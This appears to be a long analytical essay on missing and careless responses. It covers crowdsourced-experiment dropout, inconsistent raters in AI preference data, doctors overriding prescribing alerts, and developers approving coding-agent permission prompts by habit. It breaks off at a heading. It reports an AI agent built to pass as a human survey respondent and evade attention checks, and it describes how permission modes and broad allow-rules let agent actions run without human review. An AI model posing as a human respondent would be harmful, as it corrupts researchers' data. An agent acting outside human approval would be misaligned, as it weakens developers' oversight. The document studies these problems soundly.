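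Some online studies lose participants at similar rates in each condition. *Competition and moral behavior*, which pooled 45 crowdsourced experiments, found average dropout of 7.9% in one condition and 8.6% in the other. Four of the 45 showed a significant difference at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about two. This comparison was possible only because the researchers counted dropouts in each condition. Reips, Overlander and Bannert (2025), in *Dropout analysis*, recommend that papers go further and plot the share of participants remaining after each page, with a separate curve for each condition. Their software counts someone as a dropout only if no answer follows, which distinguishes leaving the study from skipping a question.

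### How far off could the result be?

Once researchers know the dropout in each group, they can work out how much damage it could have done. The usual tool comes from Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*. The analyst removes people from the group that kept more of them until the response rates match. Nobody knows which of them would have quit under the other condition, so the analyst does the calculation twice, removing first the highest scores and then the lowest. If $q_1$ is the share who answered in the group that kept more people and $q_0$ the share in the other, the fraction to remove is

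$$p = \frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 100% and $q_0$ is 65%, so the analyst removes 35 of the 100 scores from the group that gave no reasons. Without the 35 highest, that group averages 39.2, and giving reasons appears to raise scores by 18.5 points. Without the 35 lowest, it averages 60.8, and giving reasons appears to lower scores by 3.1 points. The true effect, zero, lies inside this range. Setting all 35 missing scores in the group that gave reasons to 0 or to 100 would give worst-case bounds of −12.5 and +22.5.

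Lee's range is narrower because it assumes that anyone who would finish the more demanding version would also finish the easier one. The result applies only to people who would answer in either condition, whom *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) calls always-reporters. If ten careful people quit one group and ten careless people quit the other, the assumption fails. Because the dropout rates match, the method trims nothing and returns a single wrong number. Reips and colleagues warn that equal dropout can mislead in this way, and advise recording people's background before the conditions begin so that researchers can check who left which group.

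The width of the range depends much more on the difference in dropout between the groups than on total dropout. Lee developed the method to study Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, because researchers cannot observe the wages of people without jobs. Ninety weeks after random assignment, wages were missing for about 54% of the participants, yet the estimated effect on wages lay between 4.2% and 4.3%. After four years, the data still ruled out a loss of more than 3.7% or a gain of more than 11.2%. Worst-case bounds for the same date ran from about −75% to +80%.

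When dropout differs more between groups, it may be impossible to tell whether a treatment helped or harmed. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on set protocols for working with AI, people who had to follow a protocol were less likely to hand in any work. To account for this, the researchers trimmed 23.7% of the control group's scores on one task and 29.3% on another. On the first task, the protocol's effect lay between −7.0 and −3.3 points, so it was harmful even at the most favourable end of the range. On the second, the range was −1.6 to +1.9 points, so the protocol could have helped or harmed.

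Some researchers prefer to weight the people who remain. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue with people who suspected a conspiracy behind the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, after a second attempt, those people were less likely than others to think that the truth about the new attempt would stay hidden. Some participants did not return for the second survey, so the researchers gave more weight to returners who resembled them, and the result held. Unlike Lee's method, this gives a single estimate, but it relies on the usual assumption behind weighting.

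### Persuading people to stay

Preventing dropout is better than dealing with it afterwards. Zhou and Fishbach told participants what the task involved, explained that quitting damages research, asked for their MTurk IDs and had them type "I will answer open-ended questions". Dropout in a five-minute survey fell from about 50% to about 20%.

The effect may not carry over to longer jobs. Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) tried a similar warning and pledge in a half-hour study on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, and also varied the pay (*Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*).

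| Advertised pay per hour | Basic instructions | Warning and pledge added |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25 | 44% dropped out | 36% dropped out |
| $14.50 | 24% dropped out | 23% dropped out |

Doubling the pay plainly did more than the pledge, and only the effect of pay was statistically significant. The pledge may still have had a smaller effect that the study missed, because the researchers had planned for only enough people to detect a large one.

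It also helps to tell people about the burden before random assignment, because those who dislike it then leave without distorting the comparison between groups. Reips and colleagues favour asking visitors whether they mean to take part seriously or only want to look at the pages. About 75% of those who say they only want to look will drop out, compared with 10% to 15% of the others. However, 30% to 50% of visitors fail this check. Turning them away protects the comparison between groups, but the result then describes only committed participants. If a developer wants to know what people in general think of a chatbot, the visitors turned away still count as non-respondents.

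An early warning can also fail to even out dropout between conditions. In *Data Replicada #6*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) repeated an experiment in which some MTurk workers wrote about three occasions when resources were scarce, and others about three things they had done last week. Many more people quit the scarcity task. In a follow-up with 2,101 participants, they warned half, before assigning them to a task, that they would have to count vowels as well as write, asked whether they wished to continue, and made them count the vowels. Total dropout fell dramatically, but far more people still quit the scarcity task. The vowel counting had driven out people who disliked tedious work in general, but apparently not those who would find it hard to write about scarcity.

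### Answers given with little thought

Simmons and Nelson also looked at who had stayed. Simmons read every written answer and marked those that did not sensibly follow the instructions, such as the single word "good" in place of a description. These careless participants made up 23.4% of the people who finished the scarcity task and 11.1% of the others, probably because honest people give up when they cannot think of three examples, while people who only want the money write anything. Careless participants also saw less connection between the price of a computer monitor and its quality, which was the effect that the original study had attributed to thinking about scarcity. Careful participants showed no sign of that effect.

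The original researchers replied that careless answers were equally common in both of their groups. Simmons also knew which task each person had been given when he judged the answers, although he found most cases unambiguous. Even so, the episode shows a limit of trimming by Lee's method, which adjusts for people who dropped out but not for careless answers from those who stayed.

Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone gives an acceptable answer with little thought. A satisficer might pick the first reasonable option, give every item the same score or agree with whatever the question proposes. Some people answer carelessly although they have an opinion. Others have no opinion to give, and paying them to concentrate would not help much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared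 people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers barely correlated, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

Trying to prevent non-response can make satisficing worse. A website can require an answer before people continue, but Reips and colleagues note that people resent being forced and respond with poor data.

Language models have made careless answers much harder to spot. A worker can paste a question into a chatbot and submit fluent, relevant text that would pass the kind of reading Simmons did. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed whole surveys and passed nearly all the standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. Websites can block pasting or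 record how people type, but an agent that controls the browser can type its answers instead of pasting them.

Chatbot use also makes a low dropout rate harder to interpret. People dropped out of Zhou and Fishbach's experiments when asked to write, because writing takes effort. A chatbot removes that effort, so completion rates could rise while fewer people write their own answers. Developers also use human ratings to check AI judges, which are models that score other models' outputs. If some of those ratings came from a chatbot, close agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge reflects human opinion.

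### Inconsistent raters in AI preference data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for careless or empty answers in two public datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses. For PluriHarms, 100 people rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to an AI system are.

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including the greeting, the rater had no real preference. In 14, they thought the rater had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever stood out. Most of the rest seemed to them to be misreadings. Because they examined only inconsistent ratings, these proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

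It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The two scores differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM. The paper also reports that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure is close to the rate in a pool of about 44,000 pairs, which the researchers seem to have matched by prompt alone. PRISM raters scored several models' responses to the same prompt, so many of those pairs may contain different responses that deserved different scores.

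PluriHarms tested the effect of wording with three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's control systems while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a very similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, but a 100-point difference between these two requests is hard to defend.

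The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean harm ratings by 13.2 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Here the researchers measured inconsistency in a different way. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they would vary if the same rater's scores were grouped at random:

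$$\text{inconsistency of rater } a \text{ on theme } t \;=\; \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within } t}{\text{average variance of } a\text{'s scores in random groups of the same size}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the rater's scores, and a ratio well below 1 means the rater gave prompts on that theme similar scores. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters in the other half. If the halves are equal in size, discarding the less consistent one raises the overall mean by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

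The published 18.6% probably overstates how many verdicts changed when inconsistent raters were filtered out. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure matches the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Changing 11% of the verdicts is still a substantial change to a safety dataset.

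It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. A theme such as self-harm includes both mild and serious requests. Someone who scores the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90 will have a high variance within the theme, while someone who scores them all 95 will look consistent. The measure may therefore penalise people for telling mild requests from serious ones, which could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also harsher.

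Discarding raters on this basis itself creates non-response. The developer loses only noise if their answers reflected no opinion, but if they reflected a more permissive opinion, the developer has removed people because of what they think and has itself caused the answers to be missing not at random. Weighting by background could not correct this, because age, politics, education and the other recorded traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. This also means that filtering would not single out any particular demographic group.

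Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces a better reward model. They suggest giving doubtful ratings less weight as a milder alternative to deleting them. Repeating items seems a sounder basis for either than the variance within a theme, because different answers to an identical item can't reflect a real difference between items. The researchers recommend showing each rater 5% to 8% of the items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. At their assumed price of 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. The developer could then train the reward model with and without the raters who contradicted themselves to see how much excluding them changes the result.

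Repeated items will not catch a worker who always takes "helpful" to mean "polite", and they may not catch one who sends every item to the same chatbot.

### Raters under strain

A careful rater may also judge differently on a bad day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit to test whether raters come to reward different responses when they work for long periods under stress or have been reading distressing material.

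Random variation of this kind would do little harm because it averages out over many ratings, but a lasting shift would not average out. Suppose rested raters prefer a plain, accurate response to an effusive one 60% of the time, and strained raters do so 30% of the time. If half of the comparisons come from strained raters, the plain response wins only 45% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the effusive one higher, however many comparisons the developer collects. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the problem if they all work under the same conditions.

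So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. The paper shows mathematically that averaging would not remove a persistent shift, but it does not measure raters before and after strain. Most of the public evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderators, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot responses. The two groups may overlap, since contractors may move workers between the jobs.

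The proposed audit would check finished models' responses for quick and intense emotional validation, on the suspicion that strained raters reward it. The audit has not yet been shown to measure this reliably. Even if it found such validation, there would be other explanations, such as raters' well-documented liking for responses that agree with the user. Developers could test the idea more directly by logging raters' hours, breaks and recent tasks, and giving raters the same comparison early and late in a shift.

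### Ties, skips and raters who leave

Some raters see no difference between two responses and report a tie. The standard Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow ties, so developers have to drop them, count each one as half a win for each response, or change the model. Christiano and colleagues counted half a win for each clip when raters called two clips equal. Statisticians have had versions of the model that include ties since the 1960s.

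How the developer handles ties affects the reward. Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B. Of these, 30 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 call it a tie. The reward gap that fits a win rate $w$ is $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons and the gap is 1.10. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 60% and the gap is 0.41. Dropping the ties makes A look far better than most raters thought it was. The dropped ties are not missing at random, because people are most likely to call a tie when two responses are about equally good.

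Skips are harder to interpret because a rater may choose "cannot judge" when both responses are terrible, when the question is ambiguous or when it needs expertise the rater lacks. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a high rate of such answers may point to a bad item or an unclear instruction. Developers sometimes create similar gaps by discarding items on which raters disagree, and so lose some of the cases that are hard for good reason.

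Raters may also leave a project altogether. *Methodological considerations for behavioral studies relying on response time outcomes* reports that crowdsourced experiments that run over several sessions can lose more than 75% of their participants within a week, most of them between the initial screening and the first session. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers of important datasets have the same raters repeat 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks. If the least committed raters are the ones who do not come back, this retest will make the ratings look more consistent than they are.

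## Doctors who override medication warnings

Doctors who want to prescribe a drug cannot get past a pop-up warning until they respond to it, whereas paid raters can close the browser window. Prescribing software therefore logs a response to almost every warning. Most of these responses are dismissals, and the log does not show whether the doctor made a decision about the warning or just wanted to close it.

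### From order to override

Doctors in many hospitals enter prescriptions on a computer, and the software checks each order against a database of rules and the patient's record. A warning interrupts the order if a rule matches, for example because the patient has a recorded allergy, two drugs interact, the dose is too high for someone with damaged kidneys, or the patient already takes the drug. The doctor can accept the warning and cancel or change the order, or override it by going ahead anyway, often after choosing a reason from a menu. Some systems also let the doctor defer the warning to a later visit.

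The rules that trigger allergy warnings can be very broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports 101,492 allergy warnings at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Fewer than 10% were for the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest were for a related drug, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy.

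### How often doctors override

Papers often say that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug warnings. This range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009). The reviewers found 17 relevant publications, only nine of which contained figures. The 49% comes from the start of a five-year study of allergy warnings at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate later rose to 73%. The 96% is for warnings about drug interactions of medium severity in Boston primary care. Some results fell outside the range. At one hospital, doctors overrode only 27% of warnings about serious overdoses.

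Override rates have stayed high since then. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found overall override rates from 46% to 96%. At the Alabama hospital, doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy warnings. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that doctors at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million warnings.

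A few alerts can account for a large share of overrides. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in the first half of 2023, not counting those for allergies and drug interactions. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of them produced nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the others about 75%.

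### What an override can mean

A doctor may override a warning without reading it. The doctor may also have a good reason, such as knowing that the patient has taken the drug safely for years, having dealt with the same warning last week, or having judged that the benefit outweighs the risk. Van der Sijs and colleagues therefore regarded only unjustified overrides as a problem. They also pointed out that a doctor who obeys a mistaken warning can harm the patient by cancelling a drug the patient needs.

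Researchers have had doctors, pharmacists and nurses review patients' charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and it depended heavily on the type of warning. In one of those studies, Nanji and colleagues examined warnings to American doctors treating outpatients between 2009 and 2011. Doctors overrode two types of warning at nearly the same rate, but very different shares of those overrides were judged appropriate.

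| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |

When Nanji and colleagues studied hospital inpatients, reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug warnings, 96.5% for allergies and 62% for drug interactions.

Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another, but results varied much more between hospitals. The share of kidney warning overrides judged appropriate ranged from 12% in Nanji's study to 87.5% in an intensive care unit. The hospitals had different patients and rules, and each research team wrote its own criteria, so one hospital's rate is a poor guide to another's.

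Reviewers who judge whether an override was appropriate assess the decision, not how carefully the doctor read the warning. If most allergy warnings are false alarms, a doctor who dismisses them all unread will usually be right, and reviewers would count those overrides as appropriate. The same habit would eventually lead the doctor to dismiss a warning that mattered.

Most overrides do no visible harm. In three early studies in van der Sijs's review, between 2.3% and 6% of overridden warnings preceded an adverse event. In the two studies where reviewers assessed whether the events were preventable, they considered few or none of them so. But Masud and colleagues cite research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from drugs.

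The reasons doctors record could in principle resolve the ambiguity, but they are sometimes missing or meaningless. In Alabama, the most common reason, at 43%, was that the doctor had noted the interaction and would take precautions. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they see so many false alarms that they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In the Saudi hospitals, 38% of overrides had no recorded reason. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One said that nobody had explained how to respond, "so you just choose something that makes sense". Requiring a reason, like requiring an answer to a survey question, can lead people to give an inaccurate answer instead of leaving a blank.

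### Too many warnings, or too few worth reading?

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, which means that doctors pay less attention to warnings as the number of warnings grows. When the request is for permission, as with a coding agent that asks before each command, people call it approval fatigue. Alert fatigue covers at least two problems. Doctors may get more warnings than they have time to consider, in which case they need fewer warnings or more time. They may also have learned that most warnings are not worth considering, and if they are right, the warnings need to be more accurate.

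In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of overload and of desensitization to repeated alerts in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

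Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with each additional reminder associated with a 30% lower chance of acceptance. For example, if clinicians who receive three reminders per visit accept 24% of them, those who receive four would accept about 17%. The number of patients or visits a clinician had per year made no detectable difference.

Ancker and colleagues counted how many alerts were repeats for the same clinician and patient within a year, because they could not read a million alerts to judge which were relevant. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. After overriding a drug warning once, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. They may have been keeping to their first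 decision, since a repeat seldom contains new information.

The researchers treated repetition as one source of overload, and tested repetition and overload against a third idea, desensitisation, in which people respond less to any alert the longer they live with it. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Late in the season, many patients would already have had that vaccine. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

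The 30% drop in acceptance does not show that clinicians stopped paying attention. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If a clinician has time to act on the same number of reminders at every visit, however many appear, then an increase from 3.2 to 4.2 reduces the share accepted by 24%, because 3.2 divided by 4.2 is 0.76. That is within the study's margin of error, which runs from an 18% drop to a 40% drop, so the result is consistent with clinicians who read every reminder and act on the most important one.

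Observational data cannot show that removing a reminder would make doctors accept more of the others. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, and clinicians whose patients are sicker get more reminders and may also have more good reasons to decline them. The study adjusted for how many conditions patients had, but not for anything the records lacked, such as time pressure on the day, which a yearly total of visits may not reveal. It also did not judge whether any override was appropriate, so fewer overrides would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. To find out whether removing reminders has this effect, a hospital would have to withhold some at random and see whether doctors accepted more of the rest.

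The evidence that many alerts are irrelevant is more direct. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), reviewers judged only 7.3% of 382 medication alerts clinically relevant. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share for all alerts is probably higher. Still, a doctor who gets about 13 irrelevant alerts for every relevant one has good reason to expect the next to be irrelevant.

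Newton and colleagues found that the two problems feel different to doctors. Some recognised a familiar alert from its title or layout and dismissed it in a moment, without feeling at all tired by it. Others read alerts carefully and found this exhausting. Override rates would therefore miss some of the most fatigued doctors and include many who are not fatigued.

### A blood-pressure warning that came too early

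An alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure shows how misleading an override log can be. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed its use in a trial at 15 American primary care clinics. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the alert or not. It appeared when a doctor opened the patient's chart and included ready-made orders for a blood-pressure drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it.

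The alert fired 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times and deferred it 182 times.

| Response | Number | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Override: will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 22.8% |
| Override: will review chart | 188 | 15.1% |
| Override: will discuss with patient | 179 | 14.4% |
| Override: other reason | 81 | 6.5% |
| Override: will order a different dose | 11 | 0.9% |
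| Deferral: remind me next visit | 182 | 14.6% |

Most doctors were postponing the decision, not rejecting the advice. The three most common reasons for overriding all postponed it, and together with the deferrals they make up 832 responses, or two thirds of the times the alert fired. The alert prompted doctors to prescribe before they had seen the patient. One wrote in the comment box, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

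It is unclear how many of the deferrals were sincere. Deferring was the only way to close the alert without accepting it or giving a reason, and Samal and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors may have deferred for that purpose. In 18 of the 182 cases, the doctor deferred again at the next visit, and some did so over several visits. A doctor who defers may want to decide later or may not want to decide at all, and the two look the same until later visits.

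Acceptance was not a clear signal either. Doctors who clicked "accept" still had to sign the orders, and they signed only about a third of those for the blood test. At least four prescriptions seem to have gone through by mistake. One patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it. The doctor replied that the order might have been a misunderstanding.

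Nevertheless, the alert improved care. Among patients whose doctors saw it, 49.9% received an order in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of the other patients, and their average blood pressure improved more. Because the trial was randomised, this comparison is much better evidence of the alert's value than the override log. Many doctors seem to have closed the window and placed a similar order themselves later. A hospital that switched off every alert that staff decline three times out of four would have lost these benefits.

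### Fewer warnings and better timing

One remedy is to remove warnings that nobody needs. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. This does not show that the pharmacists read the remaining alerts more carefully, because removing alerts that they always overrode would lower the rate by itself. For example, if they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removed 500 of those 930, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, and still accept the same 70.

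Deciding which warnings nobody needs is hard. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs, 2008) reports what doctors and pharmacists at a Dutch teaching hospital said about 24 drug-interaction alerts that doctors often overrode. Switching any of them off for the whole hospital proved problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about the drugs and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. A surgeon might need an alert that a kidney specialist does not, for example. Some of the doctors' reasons for wanting an alert turned off also raised safety concerns.

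Hospitals have also tried ranking warnings by severity to make serious ones stand out. At the same Dutch hospital, adding a severity level to the text informed doctors better but led them to override warnings more often. More overriding could be an improvement if doctors used the labels to skip minor warnings. But in the Boston primary care study behind the 96% figure, doctors overrode 89% of the most severe interaction warnings and 85% of the least severe, so the ranking did little to direct their attention.

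Another approach is to send warnings to someone else. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggested that a pharmacist could check less urgent warnings once a day and pass on the few that matter, and that nurses could receive warnings about when to give a drug. Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. Redirecting warnings reduces the doctor's load but not the number of false alarms, so the pharmacist may end up with the same problem.

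Warnings sometimes reach the right person at the wrong time. The most frequently overridden alert at the Mayo Clinic, with almost 300,000 overrides in six months, concerned patients' home medicines that staff had not yet verified. Pharmacists and physicians share the job of verifying them, and the alert fired when a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Al Wahsh and colleagues also found that four of the eight most overridden alerts with stable numbers existed to meet regulatory requirements, which limits a hospital's freedom to remove them.

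A useful alert can become a nuisance even when the rule that triggers it stays the same. Overrides of a Mayo Clinic alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no fault in the software. Hospitals therefore have to keep checking alerts after approving them.

### Learning which warnings to hide

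Some researchers have trained models to do this sorting automatically. The models learn from past responses to predict whether a doctor will override a warning, and the software then hides warnings that the doctor would almost certainly dismiss. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, note that the evidence for AI-based decision support comes mostly from single hospitals.

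The risk is that the model learns which warnings doctors dismiss, rather than which ones they are right to dismiss. Nanji's figures for outpatients show how much the two can differ. The following numbers apply those figures to 1,000 warnings of each type.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Appropriately | Inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 774 | 712 | 62 |
| Kidney function | 780 | 94 | 686 |

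A model given only the type of warning and the override record would treat the allergy and kidney warnings as equally useless. If it hid both, doctors would lose very little by missing the allergy warnings, but their mistakes about kidney patients would become permanent. More detailed inputs alone would not solve this, because the model would still learn to predict which warnings doctors dismiss, including those they are wrong to dismiss.

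The Alabama data suggest that override records may contain almost no information about whether a warning was relevant. In 70% of the allergy warnings, the patient had received the drug before, which makes a dangerous reaction less likely. Doctors overrode 98.9% of these warnings and 98.8% of the others. They also overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions. The override record would look the same whether nearly all the warnings were unnecessary or doctors dismissed them all out of habit.

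Masud and colleagues propose using the patient's history instead. They estimate that a hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of allergy warnings because the patient has apparently tolerated the drug. The lower figure counts only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. A history of tolerating the drug is better evidence than a doctor's click to override a warning, but it is not fully independent of such clicks, since the patient may have received the drug because a doctor overrode an earlier warning. A record that a nurse gave the drug also does not prove that the patient had no reaction. The researchers caution that habitual overriding makes it hard to know how many warnings a hospital could safely suppress.

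Hiding warnings also creates a new kind of non-response. Once the software hides a type of warning, doctors can no longer respond to it, so the developers get no evidence that the model was wrong. Weighting cannot correct this, because there are no responses to that type of warning to weight up.

Hospitals could avoid this by continuing to show a small random share of the warnings that the model would hide, much as a statistical office follows up a sample of people who did not respond. Someone would also have to judge whether the doctors' responses were appropriate, because collecting more overrides without checking them would repeat the original error. The review need not take long. Based on Nanji's figures, a pharmacist who reviewed 50 overrides of each type would expect to find about four inappropriate ones among the allergy warnings and 44 among the kidney warnings.

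### A warning that doctors could not click away

If doctors dismiss warnings too easily, a hospital can make them harder to dismiss. Brian Strom and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010 and described in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011). The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital already phoned doctors who ordered the combination, but some doctors kept prescribing it.

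The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the existing phone calls or to a new alert that blocked the order. The alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Doctors could override it only by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts. The hospital's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it initially questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from the control group.

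The researchers counted a response as successful if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered an alert. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The alert fired for 52 patients, and the monthly safety checks found four whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, critically ill, never got the preventive dose they needed. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the risk serious enough to end the trial early.

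The trial counted doctors as complying if they did not reorder within ten minutes, so its measure of success did not distinguish those who gave up on a dangerous combination from those who gave up on a necessary drug. Strom and Schinnar also say it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm, because nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. The trial therefore shows that a near-compulsory stop changes what doctors do, but not that it makes patients better off.

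Warnings can be useful, and forcing a response is not always dangerous. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patients' health also found a benefit. In one exception, surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

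The risk of a hard stop depends on what happens when the doctor does nothing. A doctor can click through an ordinary warning without thinking and the patient still gets the drug, but under Strom's alert the patient went without it if the doctor was too busy to phone. This was harmful whenever the patient needed the drug urgently. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom recommends such blocks only where there is no alternative, and gives the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

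## Developers who approve a coding agent's requests by habit

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's instructions on the developer's computer. The harness might edit a file, run tests or install a package, then return the result to the model, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. It usually pauses for the developer's permission before an action that could do harm. The work stalls until the developer answers, and approving takes a single keystroke. Developers can also turn the permission requests off.

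### How developers get past the prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has several permission modes that determine what it may do without asking. The main ones, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, are these:

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project and a few other low-risk actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common commands such as moving or copying files |
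| Plan | Mostly reading, while the agent prepares a plan for the developer to approve |
| Auto | Everything, unless a second model, called the classifier, blocks it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

Developers can add standing rules. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks them in every mode. Some prompts offer to create an allow rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows one from OpenAI's agent Codex, for a command that would replace a word in a single file. One option approved the command and switched off future prompts for `sed -i`, which can rewrite any file the developer has access to.

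Many developers take such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic counted 5% who had allowed any shell command and another 43% who had allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can.

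A session in bypass mode produces almost no human verdicts, so it resembles oversight in which the human does not answer. Under an allow-rule, the developer has approved an earlier command, and the harness applies that approval to later commands that the developer never sees.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

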